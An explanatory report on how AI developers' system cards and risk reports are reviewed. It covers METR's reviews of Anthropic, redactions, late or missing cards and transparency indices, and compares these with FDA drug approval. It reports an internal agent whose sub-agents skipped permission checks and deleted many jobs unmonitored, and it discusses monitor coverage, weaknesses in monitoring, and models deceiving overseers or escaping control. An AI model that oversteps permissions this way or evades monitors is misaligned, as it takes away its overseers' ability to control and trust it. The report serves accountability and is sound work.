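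The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader of "not yet" would naturally assume that there was some margin left, and 1.5% is practically none, because nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. METR's own estimate, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4.

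In the public version, Anthropic said it was less confident than in earlier reports that its models were below the threshold, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy, according to an article on the trading platform Webull. In one harder test, models try to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 succeeded on 50.3% and Model 2 on 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

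METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded that Anthropic has crossed it by now. In the filing for its stock market listing, made public around the same time, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

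Part of the disagreement is about whether the policy requires AI to double the pace of progress by itself. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone has raised it by a factor of about 1.8, which would fall short of that requirement. The doubling would be enough under Cotra's reading of the policy, in which AI only has to be a plausible cause. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

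The answer matters because Anthropic plans to have several protections in place by the time it reaches the threshold. These include ambitious security projects and complete logs of critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Mowshowitz judged in August that the company was not close to finishing them all.

### How independent the reviewers are

METR conducted two reviews last autumn under very different terms. The November column describes the investigation of research speed at Anthropic, during which METR also reviewed the part of the risk report on that subject.

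| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Research-speed assessment, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Private risk report, internal data and about 15 staff interviews, but no unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
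| What Anthropic removed | Nothing; METR made minor changes after feedback | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What METR could disclose | It disclosed the veto and the lack of redactions | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

If a developer can veto the publication of unfavourable reviews, the published ones will look better on average than the full set, even if their wording is unchanged. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed the developer's veto, so readers can take it into account. Outsiders cannot count the reviews a developer has blocked unless reviewers are allowed to say that a review existed.

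Readers can account for redactions more easily when a reviewer has seen the missing text. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR everything it had cut from the public version and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. METR (2026) also received an unredacted copy of a later report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which it reviewed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted similar scrutiny for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies. METR reported that, except where noted, it had not relied on any important information that the companies had redacted.

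In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. Amodei named METR as an example of such an evaluator and compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks.

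*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't be an effective check on the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff from auditing Anthropic. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's November assessment, its deepest at Anthropic, took about half a person-year of work.

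The financial ties are harder to judge. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges says is worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, financed that programme. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the foundation expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. For the November assessment, METR used the free access mostly to analyse data, which is very different from receiving a fee that its staff could spend.

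Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. This may be the most serious of the problems, though Gyges considers it the least. Better funding and new staff could fix most of the others, but as long as access depends on the company's goodwill, even an evaluator with no friends or funders in common with Anthropic has a reason to avoid offending it.

METR's record gives some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to Anthropic. It found mistakes in the February survey, called the August argument inadequate, and told the public that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence in November. But it accepted Anthropic's overall rating in all three of the reviews described here. That could be because the risk really was low, or because METR was reluctant to contradict Anthropic on the point that matters most. Readers can't tell which from the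 published reviews. It would help if METR stated beforehand what evidence would lead it to reject a rating.

Two other outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, do narrower work. They mostly supply evidence for single steps of a safety case, and neither published an assessment of whether Anthropic's eight claims together support its conclusion. The institute is a government body, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, and it can build expensive tests such as the Zero Energy network. It also published a report on an incident in its own testing, involving Mythos 5's behaviour on the live internet, which suggests it is somewhat willing to publish embarrassing facts. Apollo looks for deception and similar behaviour, and had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

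### Evidence or verdicts

If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, readers have to trust its judgement in place of the developer's, even if the reviewer is completely independent. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that reviewers should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too vague to verify or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. Cotra therefore thinks that outside investigators should work less like auditors checking off a company's claims and more like scientists, who form hypotheses and look for ways to test them.

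Publication would let rival companies copy safety methods that work, since sharing details in private is legally and socially difficult for them. It would also allow scientists outside the industry to help set standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everybody else but gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed. Publication would also expose incompetent or overly friendly evaluators, because other researchers could check their reasoning. This partly answers Gyges, since social ties matter less if a stranger can look at the same evidence and reach a different conclusion.

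Cotra acknowledges that METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the investigators can.

Readers of the November assessment are in a worse position. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, which is when a second opinion is most useful. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the full evidence.

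Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to solve the remaining problems. But such redactions conflict with Cotra's hope that companies will learn from each other's reports, because a description of how AI speeds up research at one company may help another do the same. The conflict is smaller for evidence about misalignment, since an account of how a model deceived its overseers seldom helps a competitor build a stronger model. A developer that redacts such evidence therefore needs a better reason.

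Where publishing the evidence really would be dangerous, a second team of reviewers with no ties to METR could read the unredacted version and publish its own conclusion. Agreement between that team and METR would be more convincing than one review alone, though it would not replace open evidence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees willing to talk to them, because documents and test scores seldom show what a company has decided not to look into. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

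OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

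Outsiders can't decide between the two accounts because they don't know what information the researchers shared or which rules applied to it. A company may have good reason to punish leaks of sensitive information, even to an evaluator it works with. But employees who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably say less, whichever account is true. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators and letting evaluators report any attempt to restrict those conversations.

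## What is missing, late or withheld

METR was able to tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence from the November assessment. Readers usually get no such notice when a developer leaves a test out of a card, publishes the card late or never writes one, so they have to find the gap themselves. The table lists five kinds of gap and a way to look for each.

| Gap | How to find it |
|---|---|
| No document | Take the model's exact name from the product page and look for a card or addendum that covers it |
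| Document after release | Compare the document's date with the release date, then read the change log for later additions |
| Document too thin to check | Pick one safety claim and look for the number of trials, the model version and the result that would have changed the decision |
| Evidence withheld | Look for blacked-out passages, summaries of unpublished reports, and tests mentioned without results |
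| Results that can't be compared | Check whether the test version, tools and safeguards match those behind the other score |

### Missing and late cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. Google planned to publish a detailed technical report only once the 2.5 series was generally available, so early users had to rely on the short card. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the card meager and worrisome, and that Meta's card for Llama 4 was similar in length and detail.

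OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, released that April, saying it was "not a frontier model". Tests of the more capable reasoning models OpenAI already had, such as o3, would probably have revealed any dangerous ability that GPT-4.1 had. But a weaker model can still give bad advice to a suicidal user, or be easier to jailbreak, and a reader can't learn that from another model's safety report.

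xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks later.

All three companies publish more now. Google DeepMind says its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains more essential information than its earlier cards. Its separate *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains how the company chose its biological and chemical threat scenarios and acknowledges that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain. OpenAI now publishes documents even for minor models. Its October addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra repeats many of the tests from the GPT-6 Astra card, including the one with the planted flag. Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation, according to *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), a comparison for the website Free Systems.

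Some of this improvement may be due to California's law, which since January has required a transparency report by the time of release. But OpenAI's March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro. "Pro" versions usually use more computing power for each answer, which can bring out abilities that tests of the standard version miss.

Evidence from outside testers often reaches the public late, even when the card is on time. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November, four days before the model's release on 17 November. SecureBio published its findings on 2 December, 15 days after the release.

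The delay did little harm here, because OpenAI had already fixed the main problem. With the outer filters switched off, an early version of the model had rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout. If OpenAI had not fixed the problem, customers deciding on launch day whether to adopt the model could not have learned of it from SecureBio.

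### Why length is a poor measure

Reported page counts of 319 for Claude Fable, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3 are a poor guide to whether Anthropic is more open than its competitors, because the documents serve different purposes. Google splits its material between a model card and a safety report, so its count depends on which are included. OpenAI's count is also out of date, since the preparedness assessment in the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't start until page 71.

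The section on internal deployment in OpenAI's Astra card takes up less than a page, since the next section also starts on page 7. The part on whether overseers can monitor the model's reasoning fills 28 pages. A reader who judged the card by its length would miss how little it contains about what the model does inside OpenAI.

Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards, which would take almost 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Few customers or legislators will read that much, so most people depend on summaries by the developers or by bloggers such as Mowshowitz.

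A better measure is how many of the important claims a reader could disprove from the document alone. By this measure, a paragraph that gives a pass mark, a score and the number of trials is better than ten pages of charts that omit them.

### Scores that don't match

Even when two developers each publish dozens of results, readers may be able to compare almost none of them. Campsie and colleagues found that developers often run different tests, and that when they use the same benchmark, they may choose different tasks, tools or amounts of reasoning. New tests are often better than the ones they replace, but their results can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

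*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Of these, 97 were for information about how to use the model. The paper proposes a core of 20 to 30 machine-readable fields that every important model's documentation should contain. This would make information easier to find, but scores would be comparable only if the fields also covered the test conditions.

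Comparisons can also fail within a single developer's documents. After OpenAI updated some of Astra's alignment tests in September, it put the results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone who compares a later model's score with the figure in the main text may be comparing scores from two different tests. OpenAI was right to run Astra on the new versions. Developers could do this whenever they change a test, and give the old and new scores side by side.

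### What the scored surveys measure

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other institutions, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose, including their training data and their models' effects on society. The average was 40 in December 2025, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), down from 58 in 2024. The two averages are not fully comparable because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies in between. A longer account with the same title, from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, reports that xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14, among the lowest results in the index's history.

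Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The paper suggests this is because large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to seek a high one. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better. On the resources behind a model, such as data, they averaged about five times as many points as the other nine companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers may be better able to demand such information.

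Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) uses reports submitted by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. This probably favours the first group, because a company can disclose new information in its own report. In 2024, developers' reports contained previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

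Mamirov and colleagues got a very different result for xAI, which met about 80% of their criteria. They looked at Grok 4.1, while the Stanford researchers looked at Grok 3. They also gave 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks, and had three language models vote on whether the documentation covered each topic in detail. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3, but a card can score highly for discussing jailbreaks at length even if the tests it describes are poor.

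The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven experts to judge quality as well as disclosure for its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). They graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall results and those for the two areas most relevant to system cards.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
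|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- |

The large gaps in this table mean more than the small ones. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the boundary. If the six areas count equally, a grade one full letter higher from one expert in one area would have added about 0.024, enough to keep OpenAI at C+. Experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential.

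The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades don't reflect GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4, Anthropic's August risk report or the card for Grok 4.6. The Stanford index is older, and its scores for OpenAI and Anthropic are based on o3 and Claude 4. Campsie and colleagues covered newer models, up to early September, but they compared what the cards contain and did not rank developers by openness. Readers can't use any of these surveys to judge whether a particular card from this autumn is any good.

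### Chinese and open-weight developers

None of the three Chinese companies in the safety index had published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited Alibaba with disclosing more about its models' tendency towards misalignment. It advised all three to do more than follow government rules.

Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed no biological or chemical danger tests for DeepSeek R1, compared with more than ten for Claude 4 Opus. Free Systems' index now includes cards for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but has no entry for Alibaba or Z.ai. Mistral, a French company, came last in the safety index, so poor documentation is not limited to Chinese developers.

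DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have released the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Filters on the developer's servers don't protect against misuse of downloaded copies, and a skilled user can train away a model's refusals. A risk assessment for an open-weight model therefore needs to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, including after further training by someone with bad intentions. Timing also matters more for these models, because the developer can't recall the copies if a late assessment reveals a serious danger. It could still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

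### Dangers that get little or no space

Anthropic's 186-page August risk report rates four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misalignment, and automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the report from a cybersecurity point of view, points out that hacking has no chapter or rating in the report and no threshold in the company's policy. Yet hacking influenced the report more than anything else, and the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all involved it.

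Anthropic has no threshold for cyber ability, so no stated level obliges it to add protections or stop. OpenAI has one, which is why outsiders could see that Astra had crossed it. Anthropic also gives no rating of cyber risk, so readers don't know how much risk the company thinks remains. It does test its models' hacking ability and include a section on it in its system cards, and it kept Mythos 5 from general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready.

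Some system cards also give little space to internal deployment, although it can lead to serious incidents. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that an employee had given an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use nor the sub-agents, so the company noticed only after the jobs had been deleted. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

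Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the case. It also published how much of its internal traffic the monitors read, from all of it for one kind of agent to 0.2% or less for some others. The monitors sampled 0.2% of the traffic in which the hacking incidents occurred. Such figures are more useful than a general assurance that a company monitors its models, and OpenAI and Google could publish them too.

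The safety index recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before staff use a model widely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. The next step would be to include the results in each card, such as how many alerts the monitors raised and how often staff had to intervene.

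Slow social harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot for company, loss of skills and gradual changes in political opinion, are harder to assess before release. If a model made one user in a thousand seriously isolated after six months, it would isolate a million people among a billion users. A one-month trial with 1,000 users would probably find nothing, and even a six-month trial would produce only about one case, too few to distinguish from chance.

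Developers therefore have to look for these harms after release. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a review of 13 developers by the non-profit Partnership on AI, which tracks practices such as sharing data on how people use the models, supporting research on their social effects, and reporting incidents. Stanford HAI found that the 13 companies in its index share little or no information about social or environmental effects. California's law doesn't fill this gap because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes such harms.

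The last group consists of dangers that nobody has identified yet, which developers cannot test for directly. Many tests, such as OpenAI's authorised-target test, exist only because something went wrong. A careful developer can still let experts explore a model without a fixed list of questions, report surprises that fit no category, and state what the assessment leaves out. Anthropic, for example, states that its protections against model theft are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Readers can also compare a card's headings with recent incidents. If a kind of incident has been in the news for months and no section of the card covers it, the developer should explain why.

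### Reasons for withholding evidence

Developers give three main reasons for leaving evidence out of public documents. Each is valid for some information, but developers sometimes apply it too broadly.

Some details, such as a working jailbreak or a biology protocol, could help an attacker. A reader can test whether this risk justifies an omission by asking whether the missing information would change what an attacker does.

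Anthropic's August report lists ten measures against theft of the company's models. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them, then blacked out the caveats without identifying which six, as ai.rud.is notes. Security is a plausible reason, since the caveats could show a thief where the weak points are. But readers can't tell whether the caveats are trivial or affect the most important protections. An outside security firm could read the caveats and publish an overall judgement without naming the measures.

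Developers also withhold information to protect trade secrets. Mamirov and colleagues explain that detailed documentation can expose a company's training methods, data sources or design choices. Readers rarely need these to check a safety claim. They can test a developer's appeal to trade secrets by checking whether a competitor has already published the same kind of information. In the 2024 transparency index, at least one developer had disclosed enough to earn the point on 96 of the 100 indicators. This doesn't settle every case, because the developers that disclosed an item may have had less to lose.

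Developers also worry that models will learn the tests. If the questions and answers appear online, they can end up in training data, and a later model may score well from memory. A description of how monitors fail could also teach a model to evade them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic gave this reason for describing certain weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted version of the August report. These concerns justify keeping test questions and monitoring weaknesses private, but not scores, sample sizes or error margins. They also no longer justify withholding a test once the developer has retired it. OpenAI could publish its retired tests in full, unless the questions are dangerous in themselves, so that outsiders could judge how good the earlier evidence was.

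Sometimes evidence is missing because it was never recorded or wasn't kept. A setting that disabled biology filters at Anthropic's human-feedback vendors for eleven months also stopped the system from recording suspicious requests. Anthropic later used a newer model to search the transcripts it still had. Excluding authorised attack tests, the search flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. That is fairly reassuring, but the search couldn't cover transcripts that Anthropic no longer had.

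### The departure of OpenAI's lead report writer

The people who write these documents know what the company removed from the drafts. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

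The criticism deserves attention because few people were better placed to see how OpenAI turned its findings into public documents. But the charge of a broken culture is general, and doesn't show that any particular card is false or omits an important result. OpenAI's reply is just as general, since it concerns how the company manages risk and doesn't explain how readers could know that the reports are complete. OpenAI could address that by letting an outside reviewer compare the internal findings on a model with the published card and report any important omission.

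### The gaps in three current models

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 all came out after the surveys described above. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to Argon's safety on 13 October. Two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Carbon as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Argon's cybersecurity results are therefore a particularly poor guide to Carbon's abilities in that area.

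| Gap | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | Has a card, shared with Mythos 5.2 | Has a card, shared with GPT-6.2 Sol | Argon has a safety report; for Carbon, look for one that names it |
| Document after release | Card dates from the month of release, but the latest full risk report covers models only up to 15 July | Card came out on release day; results from the UK institute and SecureBio followed 14 and 15 days later | The Argon report's cover gives only the month, so check the exact date against the release |
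| Too thin to check | No stated score that would have crossed CB-2 in the biology exercise | No numerical limit for deciding whether the safeguards are good enough | About one page on elicitation in the Argon report |
| Evidence withheld | Anthropic could edit METR's summary; the August risk report has redactions | Check for unpublished reports behind the summaries; the full safeguards report on GPT-6 Astra stayed internal | Check whether Argon's outside testers published their own findings |
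| Results that can't be compared | Many danger tests used Mythos or versions without safeguards | Some alignment tests changed after the GPT-6 Astra card came out | Google defines its thresholds by expected harm, and OpenAI mostly by ability |

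## How a new drug is assessed before sale

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The company pays for and runs the trials, much as an AI developer runs most of its own tests. But the FDA can block a trial before it starts, sees the data on every participant, and decides whether the drug can be sold. To follow the steps in order, suppose a company has developed a new painkiller for arthritis.

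### From the laboratory to phase 3

The company first tests the painkiller on cells and animals. It then sends the FDA the results and its plan for the first trial in people, which can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An ethics committee must also approve the plan, and participants must give informed consent. In the EU, the company needs authorisation from each country where it runs the trial. To get drugs into human trials sooner, the FDA launched a pilot in September 2026 that pairs drugmakers with research institutions (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

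The closest equivalent at an AI developer is the decision to let staff use a new model. OpenAI restricted early internal use of GPT-6 Astra but didn't need outside permission to begin it.

Human trials normally have three phases. The numbers below are typical, though trials for rare diseases can be much smaller and vaccine trials much larger.

| Phase | People | Length | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
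| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | What dose can people tolerate, and what does the body do with the drug? |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to two years | Does the drug seem to work, at what dose, and with what common side effects? |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | One to four years | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing treatment, and what less common side effects does it have? |

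In phase 3, the company assigns patients at random to the new painkiller or to a comparison treatment, such as a placebo (a dummy pill). Ideally, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which treatment. Arthritis pain comes and goes, and people tend to join a trial when theirs is bad, so many would feel better 12 weeks later whatever they took. The company uses the comparison group to estimate how many patients would improve without the new drug.

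A well-designed trial can still fail if it is carried out poorly. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, gives the example of a drug whose effects let many patients work out that they are not on the placebo. If the main outcome is how far patients can walk in six minutes, knowing they are on the drug may change how hard they try, and the FDA may refuse to count the trial.

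System cards contain few comparisons between people with and without the product, and the published results that Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 biology exercise don't include one. But AI developers have the advantage that they can run a model through tens of thousands of tasks in days, usually without putting anyone at risk.

### Why the company names its main outcome in advance

Before the phase 3 trial produces results, the company has to state which outcome will decide whether the drug worked, such as the change in pain after 12 weeks, and how it will analyse the data. The FDA wants the plan to be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the analysis.

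A drug trial might record pain, stiffness, walking and sleep at five different times, which gives 20 possible outcomes. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work on any one of them. If the company could pick its main outcome after seeing the results, and the 20 outcomes were independent, a useless drug would have about a 40% chance of succeeding on at least one. Real outcomes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 2.5%.

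US law also requires companies to register most trials after phase 1 on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry lists the main outcome, so anyone can later check whether the company changed it.

AI developers do something similar when they set a pass mark before a test, as OpenAI did for Astra's gene-therapy task. But no public register lists the tests a developer plans to run, so readers can't tell whether the developer dropped one after seeing the result.

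### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) showed how much difference selective publication can make. They compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the articles in medical journals. The FDA's files include failed trials because companies must tell the agency in advance about trials they intend to use for approval (*Hiding negative trials by pooling them*).

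| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%). Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) looked positive. Most of the difference comes from the trials missing from the journals. The rest comes from 11 trials that the FDA had not judged positive but whose articles conveyed a positive result.

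The articles made the drugs' average effect look about a third larger than the FDA's data did, though this does not mean the drugs were useless. The study could not establish whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Either way, doctors and patients got a distorted picture of the drugs, even though the FDA had seen the full data.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, covered 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). The newer trials came after journals and lawmakers had tightened the rules on registration and reporting, which may explain the improvement, though 15 negative trials are a small sample. For one of the four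 drugs, vilazodone, journals still published both positive trials and none of the five negative ones.

Someone reading a system card is in much the same position as a doctor reading those journals, because the developer chooses which results to include. Unlike with drugs, nobody outside the company has a complete file to compare with the card.

### The application and the FDA's own analysis

If phase 3 goes well, the company applies for approval. The application contains the results of its trials (including failed ones), the animal studies, manufacturing details, a proposed label, and data files with each participant's records. A system card is far shorter, but the public can read it, whereas the full drug application stays confidential.

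The FDA's statisticians and doctors rerun the main analysis using individual patients' data and test whether the conclusion depends on the company's assumptions. Inspectors may visit hospitals to check the data against patients' files.

A reviewer who sees only the company's summary of a trial might not be able to calculate how patients who dropped out affect the result. In a hypothetical trial, 500 people take a painkiller and 500 take a placebo. Of the 400 who finish on the painkiller, 240 improve, which is 60%. Of the 450 who finish on the placebo, 225 improve, which is 50%. But people may have dropped out because the painkiller didn't help or made them ill. If the FDA counts every dropout as a failure, the rates become 48% and 45%, and the painkiller's advantage shrinks from ten percentage points to three.

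European regulators have relied more on the companies' own analyses. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose experts advise the European Commission on approvals, began a pilot in 2022 to run its own analyses of patient-level data.

The closest equivalent for AI models is an outside tester who repeats a developer's test, as SecureBio did with the virology questions. No outside body routinely receives the transcripts behind all the results in a card.

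The FDA normally takes 10 to 12 months to review an application. In June 2025 it announced a pilot to cut this to one or two months for drugs that served national priorities. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that 22 drugs received vouchers for the fast review and 12 of them have been approved. Critics suspected favouritism towards companies that had met President Trump's demands, for instance on prices. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the pilot, but the health department says the pilot is continuing. Even this fast review gave the regulator more time than the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1.

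### One pivotal trial or two

A *pivotal* trial provides the main evidence for approving a drug. For decades the FDA generally expected two. In February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one would normally be enough if other evidence supported it, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or trials of similar drugs. Congress had allowed approval on this basis since 1997, but the FDA had not made it the default.

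The case for requiring two successful trials is that a useless drug is less likely to pass both by chance. Its chance of passing is 250 in 10,000 with one trial, and 6 in 10,000 if the company runs only two and both must succeed. If the company runs seven and needs any two to succeed, the chance rises to about 120 in 10,000, so the regulator has to know about every trial.

A second trial matters more when fewer of the drugs that reach this stage work. Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs and each trial detects 90% of the effective ones. If 500 are effective, a single trial lets through 450 effective drugs and 12 or 13 useless ones. If only 100 are effective, it lets through 90 effective drugs and 22 or 23 useless ones, so a fifth of the approved drugs don't work. In that case, requiring two successes would leave 81 effective drugs and probably no useless ones, but patients would lose nine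 effective drugs.

Prasad and Makary argue that companies now understand much better how a drug works before they test it, so fewer useless drugs reach testing. They also point out that repeating a badly designed trial doesn't fix its flaws, and that a pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million. They would still ask for a second trial in some cases, such as when the drug's mechanism is vague. According to the draft guide of June 2026, the usual statistical standard may also be too weak for a single trial if there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work.

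*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. But its practical effect may be modest, because *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that approvals had most often had one supporting study since 2017.

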